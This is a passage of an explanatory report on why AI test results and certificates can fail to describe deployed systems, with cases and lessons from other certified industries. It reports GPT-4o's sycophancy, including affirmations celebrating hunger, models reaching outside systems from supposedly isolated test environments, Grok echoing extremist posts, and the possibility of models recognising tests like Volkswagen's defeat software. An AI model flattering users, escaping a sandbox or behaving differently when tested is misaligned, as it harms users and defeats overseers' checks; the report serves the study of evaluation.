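- Expert testers talked to the model. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) wasn't explicitly on their list of things to look for.
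- In a small trial with real users, known as an A/B test, people seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the tests before release measured it. The update scored well on those tests, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to rely on the scores and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

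The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

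OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

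Unrealistic conditions can't be the whole explanation, because the A/B test involved real users having real conversations. OpenAI measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like flattery. So premise 4 can hold and the test can still miss the harm if it measures the wrong thing. An auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its own release procedure would probably have found little wrong, since the company had run the checks and considered the results.

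### What evaluators could report

Readers can allow for many of these weaknesses if the laboratory tells them how it ran the tests. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to publish a statement of evaluation scope, listing the functions tested, the interactions not yet tested, and a schedule for testing those interactions. They also want providers to declare which parts of a system behave randomly and to supply an environment where third parties can rerun the tests. Under their proposal, the people who try to break the system would be organisationally independent of the people who built it.

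For the triage assistant, such a statement might report that the laboratory ran 10,000 different conversations in English and its grading model found no dangerous replies. It would add that the grader caught 80 per cent of the known dangerous replies clinicians used to check it. It would also disclose that 300 of the conversations concerned small children, that the laboratory's staff wrote all the messages, and that nobody tested attachments or conversations in Polish or Urdu. The hospital manager could then work out that the result is consistent with up to about 75 dangerous replies a day, even if real patients write exactly like the laboratory's staff. The bound for small children would be about 1 in 80 conversations, and there would be no bound for patients who write in Polish or Urdu.

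## How does the running system come to differ from the one assessed?

An honest test report describes one assessed configuration. The hospital manager also needs to know that patients are using that configuration (premise 3), and that later changes won't make it worse (premise 5). After a standard is written, someone interprets it, a laboratory sets up the test, the developer picks a version to release, and engineers write the software that runs it. The deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users, then adds instructions and tools. Any of them can create an implementation gap, a difference between what a standard describes and what someone builds, tests or runs under its name.

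These gaps have four main causes, which often occur together but call for different remedies. Two people can read an ambiguous text differently in good faith, and clearer wording helps. An error is a change that nobody intended, so the maker needs monitoring to find it. In a deliberate substitution, someone supplies something other than what they claim, and only a check outside their control is likely to expose it. A legitimate change, which the maker makes openly and for a good reason, calls for a record and perhaps a new test.

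### Two readings of one rule

Suppose a standard requires "the model" to recognise 98 per cent of scripted emergencies. Three developers can all honestly report a pass even if one tests the language model alone, another tests it with its filters and tools, and a third counts "you may want to seek urgent care" as advice to call an ambulance.

In April 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, changed its marking of multiple-choice questions to accept replies in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised the overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43, but raised the larger Llama 4 Maverick's only from 49 to 50. The old marking rule had therefore accounted for about half of the original 13-point gap between the two models.

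Whoever runs the test controls this link. A training standard wouldn't reveal the difference, but an evaluation standard would if it fixed the marking rules and required laboratories to keep the raw replies so that others could re-mark them.

### Test environments that were not isolated

The laboratory also controls the model's settings, tools and network access during a test. When testers examine dangerous skills such as hacking, they usually try to isolate the test environment so that the model can't affect anyone outside it. In 2026 several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems from test environments they had meant to isolate.

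Apart from the harm to outsiders, an error like this makes the report wrong about the test conditions. A score can be too high if the model found help outside the environment, and a result that supposedly describes behaviour in a simulation may describe behaviour in the real world. The same can happen with harmless systems. If the triage assistant's laboratory thinks the look-up tool uses a frozen copy of the hospital's guidelines, but the tool actually uses the live version, nobody can reproduce the results after the guidelines change.

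Even if an evaluation standard requires isolation, an auditor who reads only the test plan could miss the fault, because the plan will include isolation whether or not it works. Someone has to test the isolation before the evaluation starts and record the environment's network traffic during the evaluation.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

A developer may release a different version of a model from the one that was assessed. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which ranked second on the site but was different from the version released for download.

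LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, and it fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted the ranking for style. LMArena added the downloadable version to the ranking, and it was in 32nd place on 12 April. The ranks exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because neighbouring models often have very close scores, but the experimental version's second place would still have misled a buyer who relied on it.

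LMArena's rules were partly to blame. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it was updating the policy (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Meta chose the version knowingly, although an ambiguous rule allowed it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was highly critical of Meta by then, but his account fits the company's own announcement.

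Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that Meta tested 27 anonymous models there in March 2025 alone. Testing many versions inflates a developer's top score here too, even if the developer releases the version that earned it. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest of their noisy scores is on average about two standard errors too high.

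A training standard wouldn't help here, since both versions could have come from training that conformed to it. An evaluation standard could require the report to identify the tested weights (the numbers a model learns in training) by a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code. A hospital that downloads a model can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the report, but a hospital that uses a model through another company's servers can't make this check because it has no access to the file.

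### Three faults in Anthropic's serving software

Serving software directs each request to a server and selects each word using the probabilities the model calculates. A fault in this software can change the replies even if the weights are the same ones the laboratory tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

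On 5 August Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had configured for an upcoming feature that handled much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed requests among servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. The problem was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 per cent of requests on Amazon's service and affecting less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

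If the triage assistant had the same fault and steady traffic, the initial error rate would send about 1,600 conversations a day to the wrong servers. At the rate in Anthropic's worst hour, about 1,300 conversations would be misrouted in a single hour.

The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One was a misconfiguration that occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. The other appeared when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for a chip), and the software sometimes discarded the most probable next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

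Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and trying changes on small groups first. Its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could examine. Sampling the live service might not have been enough either, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original request, so an assessor would have learned little more about the routing from 100 messages in one conversation than from one.

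These are Anthropic's own figures, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its faults. No training standard would have caught these faults, because they were not in the model's weights. An evaluation standard could have caught them only by requiring frequent tests through the live service, across many separate conversations and every channel customers use to reach the model. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

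### Models hosted by other companies

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how other companies run them. When early users of Llama 4 reported uneven quality, Meta replied that hosts needed several days to get their implementations right. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that hosts limited the Scout model's input to 128,000 or 328,000 tokens (word fragments), although Meta advertised 10 million. Customers can easily discover such a limit, but it is much harder for them to notice quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and money.

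Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes that needs only the model's replies. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished paragraphs, to a trusted copy of the model and to the host, and collects about ten replies per prompt from each.
2. The tester compares pairs of replies to the same prompt. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same character.
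3. The tester calculates a distance between the two sources:

> distance = average similarity within the trusted replies + average similarity within the host's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

4. The tester repeats the calculation many times with two groups that both come from the trusted copy, which shows how large the distance can get by chance. If the host's distance is larger than nearly all of these, the test flags the host.

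If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source. If the average similarity is 8 within each source and 8 between them, the distance is 8 + 8 − 2 × 8 = 0. If the average between them is 6 instead, the distance is 8 + 8 − 2 × 6 = 4.

In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across several kinds of alteration. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from the same weights at 16-bit precision. In their audit of commercial hosts, Gao and colleagues accepted either precision as faithful.

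The audit, in the summer of 2024, covered 31 endpoints at nine companies. Each endpoint was one company's service for one version of Meta's Llama model. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published. The false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent per endpoint, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the replies.

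The test can't show why a flagged endpoint's replies differ. The cause may be an error, an undisclosed way of saving money or a different model. The test also can't show whether the replies are worse. On a coding benchmark, larger distances were associated with larger differences in accuracy, but only moderately (R² = 0.39). One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no host in the audit saw the results before publication.

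*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", which are third-party services that claim to provide access to well-known models but might substitute others. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that differed statistically from the official models' replies on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. A separate method, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers, supported this result. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service always provides the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A dishonest host could also use the genuine model whenever it recognised a tester's questions.

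Honest mistakes can also cause serious differences. Kimi K2 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run it on vLLM, an open-source serving program. At first, the model's tool calls, the structured requests it uses to operate other programs, were "broken". On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 tool calls in a standard check with no formatting errors. Broken tool calls could stop the triage assistant from looking up the hospital's guidelines.

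Moonshot has responded by testing the hosts itself. In the 15 November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the host Fireworks made 1,703 tool calls, all correctly formatted, while Moonshot's own service made 1,958. A host can therefore format every call correctly and still behave differently, so the verifier also compares the situations in which each service calls a tool. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes further checks, including long mathematics problems that expose faults that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find problems before release. An independent body would be a better judge, because Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the reference, but Moonshot has published most of the tests for others to run.

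A training standard applies to the developer, who may not know which companies host its model. An evaluation standard would reveal a host's changes only if it required a separate test of each host.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The deployer usually controls both the system prompt (the written instructions a model receives before a user's message) and the code that assembles it. Elon Musk's company xAI both develops and deploys Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

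Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. After experimenting with the wording, xAI blamed three lines instructing Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok tended to echo extremist posts when it should have refused to answer or replied responsibly. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

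Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes xAI as calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, a test of the model alone would have given the same results before and after the update. The explanation suits xAI, since a few bad lines are less embarrassing than a bad model. A model with stronger safety training might also have resisted those lines. Either way, a training standard would not have covered the change, and an evaluation standard would have caught it only by requiring retesting of the complete system after every code change.

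xAI had promised stricter procedures two months earlier. In May it blamed another incident on an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt. CNBC Africa reported that the company would add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock. A rule about editing the prompt may not have covered changes to the code that assembles it. After the July incident, members of Congress asked xAI whether it had followed its usual testing process before each update and whether there had been warning signs, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

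The company also began publishing Grok's system prompt. This makes deliberate edits easier to see, but the July failure happened because code added unintended text to the prompt. To detect such additions, someone has to record the complete instructions the model receives.

A hospital could cause the same problem less noticeably. If patients complain that the triage assistant alarms them, a manager might add "Keep replies short and reassuring" to its instructions. The assistant might then recommend an ambulance less often, and neither the developer nor the laboratory would know.

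### Updates made for good reasons

Most updates are legitimate. The triage assistant's maker should update it when the guidance on strokes changes, or when a new model misses fewer heart attacks. Leaving the assistant unchanged to keep its test report valid would harm patients.

But the risks of small changes accumulate. Suppose the maker changes the assistant once a week, and each change has a 98 per cent chance of keeping missed emergencies within the limit. If these chances are independent and nobody repairs a bad change, the probability that the assistant stays within the limit all year is about 35 per cent (0.98⁵²). Changes can also interact, as they did in the GPT-4o update. If an evaluation standard requires only one test before release, that test would not detect either problem.

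The hospital could use model equality testing to detect changes by comparing the system's current replies with those saved on the day of the assessment. Each of Gao and colleagues' audits cost less than a dollar. A weekly test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²), and it would flag improvements as well as faults. The hospital should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the maker what has changed.

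The maker can tell how the running system differs from the one assessed only if it has kept good records. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require tamper-evident logs for safety-relevant functions, including the model's identity and version, its inputs and outputs, the data sources it used and every tool call. Their list doesn't mention the version of the serving software, which changed in Anthropic's case, and it would cover Grok's outdated instructions only if "inputs" included the whole system prompt. They also want standards to separate what providers can monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing.

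The table sets out the links in order, with the kind of gap in each case.

| Link | What can change | Case | Record or check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the standard | What counts as the model or as a correct answer | Artificial Analysis's marking of Llama 4 Scout (ambiguity) | Written marking rules and stored raw replies |
| Assessed configuration | Settings, tools and network access during the test | Test environments that laboratories wrongly believed were isolated, 2026 (error) | A test of the isolation beforehand and a record of network traffic |
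| Released version | The weights | Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, 2025 (deliberate choice under an ambiguous rule) | A hash of the tested weights and a list of every version tested |
| Serving software | Routing, hardware and word selection | Anthropic's three faults, 2025 (error) | Repeated tests through the live service on every channel |
| Hosting by others | Precision, settings or the model itself | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints, 2024 (cause unknown); shadow APIs, 2026 (suspected substitution) | Model equality testing against a trusted copy |
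| Prompts, code and tools | Instructions and the code that assembles them | Grok, July 2025 (error) | A log of the complete instructions as the model receives them |
| Later updates | Any of the above | GPT-4o, April 2025 (intended change with a harmful result) | A dated record of changes and a comparison with replies saved at the assessment |

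## What happened when other industries certified procedures?

Implementation gaps can make a certificate misleading in a particular case, but a procedure standard might still make most systems safer. There is little evidence yet on whether developers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 supply better AI. Other industries have certified procedures for decades, and in some, public authorities record injuries or pollution, so researchers can compare certified organisations with the rest. The comparison is fair only if it accounts for self-selection, because organisations that choose to seek a certificate may already have been safer, or more dangerous, than the others.

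### Workplace injuries under OHSAS 18001

OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001, was a management system standard for workplace health and safety. It required companies to have certain processes but set no maximum injury rate. The most favourable evidence comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces.

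The researchers dealt with self-selection in two steps. They first used propensity score matching, which uses a workplace's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to seek a certificate, so that certified workplaces can be compared with uncertified ones that have similar estimates. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how the two groups changed over time. Suppose injuries fell from 10 to 6 a year in certified workplaces and from 9 to 7 in the matched uncertified ones. The estimated effect of certification would be 2 fewer injuries a year, because the matched group suggests that injuries would have fallen by 2 anyway.

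Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent. The certified workplaces already had fewer cases than comparable ones before certification. LRQA, which sells certification, reports in *The Future in Focus* that ten certification bodies supplied records of just over 1,300 certifications. According to BSI, the analysis focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces. BSI's claim that the research "conclusively" proved that such a standard is beneficial is too strong, because matching only accounts for characteristics that researchers can see. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might both seek a certificate and prevent accidents in other ways.

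*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found no improvement after certification. It compared 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that didn't, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters already had 14 per cent fewer severe accidents than the matched workplaces two years before certification, and 15 per cent fewer three years after it. Either safer workplaces sought certificates, or the standard helped workplaces become safer while they prepared for their first audit.

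The effect may also depend on the type of firm. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 Ontario firms that had certified safety management systems with 310 that didn't, using data from 2009 to 2020. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 28 per cent more in the certified firms, but the rate of injuries that didn't keep people off work showed no difference. The benefit was greatest among larger, recently certified construction firms and absent outside construction. They warn that unmeasured self-selection may explain part of the result even in construction.

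Self-selection matters more to a regulator than to a buyer, because a regulator who wants to make a standard compulsory needs to know whether it causes improvement. A buyer can benefit from the certificate even if the standard doesn't cause improvement, since certified workplaces in both the American and the Danish data were safer on average.

### Pollution under Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, when public trust was low after accidents such as the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much.

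King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

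Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, which is the opposite of the self-selection in the OHSAS studies. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. But when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which controls for stable differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore gives no evidence that the programme sped up its members' progress, and only weak evidence that it slowed it. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

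The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50 per cent over the period. A member firm could therefore truthfully say that it had joined Responsible Care and that its emissions had fallen sharply, although the programme may not have caused the fall.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions and outside checks. Firms assessed themselves each year, and the association had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A similar industry programme for nuclear power plants seemed to work better, but a government regulator backed it and could order a shutdown.

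In 2002 the industry replied that the study was out of date. It said that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King has since suggested that effective programmes need impartial checks, a forum where members can change the rules, and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

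Two differences could explain why OHSAS 18001 worked better than Responsible Care. OHSAS 18001 had outside auditors, which Responsible Care at first did not, and the programmes also differed in who suffers the harm. An employer loses working time and often pays higher insurance premiums when its staff are injured, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The triage assistant's maker is more like the chemical firm, because a patient bears most of the harm from a missed heart attack.

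### One ISO 14001 certificate and two levels of effort

Even with outside auditors, certified firms may not all make the same effort. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, have found different average effects. In 2011 Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann examined how well certified facilities had implemented it. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities didn't differ significantly in environmental performance. Facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the poor implementers hadn't invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their systems.

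Both groups had the same certificate, so customers couldn't use it to tell them apart. The average also hid the better performance of the firms that took the standard seriously. A similar average for AI developers wouldn't show that a procedure was useless, because many of them might not have met premise 1, that the maker really followed the procedure. The comparison doesn't prove that good implementation caused the better results, since well-run facilities might both implement standards carefully and pollute less.

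### A certified quality system and the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. European law required a "notified body", a certifier that a government has approved for the task, to audit PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design and carry out surveillance. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical silicone. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* (Verbruggen and van Leeuwen) describes how PIP kept the purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit and never inspected the business records or had the implants inspected. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands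 of women had received PIP implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV, and the case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, as C-219/15. The court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But they did have to act with due diligence, and if evidence indicated that a device might not comply with the law, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations.

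A certifier is unlikely to find such evidence if it only makes announced visits to a firm that is hiding something. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that certification isn't designed to detect fraud and depends largely on firms being willing to follow the rules. Schmitt argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed PIP, but some of the invoices were false. A chemical test of implants taken from hospitals would have been harder to evade, though it would have needed several implants because only some contained the wrong gel. If half did, five implants chosen at random would all have contained the right gel about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).

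The Court of Justice left TÜV's liability to national courts, which disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it couldn't conclude that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud. France's highest court confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV was liable. In January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered the company to pay 371 women between 6,000 and 47,000 euros each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples.

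### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The authorities tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The cars passed because Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and switched on the full emission controls. The software reduced those controls in ordinary driving.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work, and the report came out in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which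 showed that a diesel car could meet it in real traffic. Volkswagen admitted to the American authorities in September 2015 that it had deceived them.

The EU had already been preparing an on-road test, which became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017. Traffic, hills and weather vary, and portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so the test allows a margin known as the conformity factor:

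> permitted on-road emissions = laboratory limit × conformity factor

The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The on-road limit was at first 2.1 times as high, or 168 milligrams. For new types of car, it fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit in 2020 (about 114 milligrams) and to 1.1 times in 2023 (88 milligrams).

The first margin was much larger than measurement error justified, partly to give carmakers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it in court. They won in 2018, when the EU's General Court held that the Commission had no power to weaken a limit set by legislators. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. Too generous a margin can remove much of a realistic test's value, and the choice of margin is partly political.

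### Weak keys from certified chips

PIP and Volkswagen deceived their assessors, but Infineon, a German chipmaker, apparently made an honest mistake that evaluators didn't notice. Its chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method in which the user picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the two primes from the product. In 2017 researchers showed they could do this for keys from Infineon's chips, and named the flaw ROCA.

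The flaw came from a shortcut for finding primes quickly. Every prime p that the chips produced had the form

> p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is the product of the smallest prime numbers (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), k and a are random whole numbers, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. This form is dangerous because it limits which primes the chip can generate. If M is 210, for example, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but a prime of this form can leave only 12. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12 remainders, so the published number is a clue to how the chip made the key. Infineon's M was far larger and ruled out all but a tiny fraction of the possible primes.

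An attacker could then search the remaining possibilities. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* cites an estimate of about 50 years of processor time for a 2,048-bit key, a common length. At that rate, an attacker with 600 processors could finish the search in about a month.

The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 (the predecessor of FIPS 140-3) and the Common Criteria, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the web page of the researchers who found it. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, with evaluation assurance levels from 1 to 7. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) states that the chip and its firmware were certified at level 5+, which it calls "pretty extensive". The faulty key generator was part of that firmware, so the certificate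 covered the part that failed.

A higher level means that evaluators examined the design more deeply and tried harder to break the product, not that the mathematics is stronger. The Common Criteria don't cover the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, which national schemes can choose to assess. Many ordinary tests would also have given good results, because the chips produced genuine primes of the right length and, according to Infineon, the functions for encrypting, decrypting and signing weren't affected. To find the flaw, someone had to collect keys and look for a pattern that nobody had told them to expect.

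The fix also had to be certified. eeNews Europe's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability* quotes Infineon as saying that an updated function had passed evaluation and was being certified and rolled out. A similar problem arose later with EUCLEAK, an attack that can clone certain security devices. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had this weakness and needed recertification with new software. Evaluators can only test for attacks that they know about or devise themselves.

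### Does a strict process make software safer?

Engineers who write safety-critical software have argued about procedure standards for decades. In aviation, the standard DO-178C sets objectives for planning, reviewing and testing software. The number of objectives rises with the harm a failure could cause, from 26 at level D, where the effects would be minor, to 71 at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly note in *Software Safety Arguments* that most such standards prescribe processes for each level, and that developers mainly show software is fit for use by appealing to the standard.

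In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) asked what evidence there is that risk varies with the integrity level, and questioned some of the assumptions behind the standards. He saw potential advantages in "evidence frameworks", which require the developer to provide evidence about the finished software. But he concluded that neither approach could easily show that developers had reduced a risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

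Comparing the failure rates of software at different levels wouldn't settle the question. Failures at the strictest level are too rare to give a precise rate, as Littlewood and Strigini's calculations show. Level A projects may also have more experienced engineers and simpler functions, so a lower failure rate wouldn't prove that the 71 objectives had caused it.

Defenders of the process approach point to aviation's safety record. In 2011 the computer scientist John Rushby argued that the rules seemed to work, because serious accidents due to software were so rare, but that nobody knew exactly why. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners later crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software followed a dangerous specification and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

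DO-178C is meant to ensure that software meets its requirements, while other standards cover whether those requirements are safe. The crashes are therefore weak evidence against DO-178C, but they show that it can't assure the safety of the whole aircraft. Aviation's good safety record can't all be credited to DO-178C either, because the industry also relies on trained pilots, backup systems, independent accident investigations and designs that change slowly.

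A mathematical model can connect process records to failure rates. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) treat each stage of development as creating faults, detecting them or both. For example, if designers make 100 mistakes, reviewers catch 70 per cent of them and testers catch 80 per cent of the rest, then 6 remain. They applied the method to two projects at a company that develops safety-critical systems, and also used data from its past projects.

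An estimate of the remaining faults can then give an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose one fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour, and engineers remove it as soon as it shows up. The probability that it's still there after T hours of use is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is

> λ × e^(−λT)

This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. Faults that cause frequent failures have probably shown up by then, and faults that cause failures very rarely contribute little. For N remaining faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

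> N / (eT)

With 20 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is about one failure in 1,360 hours. That is far too weak for an airliner, but it turns a fact about the process into a claim about behaviour. The bound depends on a good estimate of the number of faults, real use that stays much the same, and repairs that don't create new faults.

### What AI can borrow from these industries

The bound is hard to apply to a language model. A model's weaknesses aren't separate mistakes that reviewers can count and programmers can remove one at a time, so N has no clear value. Retraining to fix one weakness may create others, and T arguably restarts from zero each time the maker replaces the model.

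Frequent updates cause less trouble for studies of certified organisations. Over a three-year follow-up like the Danish one, the triage assistant's maker might use several models, so researchers would learn little about any one of them. But the certificate belongs to the maker, which stays the same, so they could still test whether certified makers' assistants missed fewer emergencies over the whole period. They would need outcome data. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because American law made factories report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A health ministry could create the data for triage assistants by requiring hospitals to report missed emergencies in a common format.

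Unannounced product checks would be easier with AI than with implants. An assessor can pose as a patient and talk to the assistant at any time, without visiting the maker or operating on anyone. Judging the result is harder, because clinicians have to decide whether a reply was dangerous and may disagree, whereas a chemist can compare an implant's gel with the approved formula.

The on-road car test is a useful model where the harm is as specific as nitrogen oxide emissions. A regulator could limit missed emergencies to 1 per cent in the laboratory and 1.1 per cent in use, although telling those rates apart would take a very large number of graded conversations. No instrument measures harmful replies in general. Investigators could also look for the code that Volkswagen's cars used to recognise the test, whereas a language model's ability to recognise tests may be spread across billions of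 parameters.

ROCA may be the closest parallel, because people also keep finding new ways to make language models misbehave. One faulty library weakened products from many companies, and a flaw in a popular base model could likewise weaken every assistant built on it. Once Infineon's engineers knew about the problem, though, they could fix its cause by generating primes differently. A developer can train a language model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak, but often can't show that a slightly different prompt won't work.

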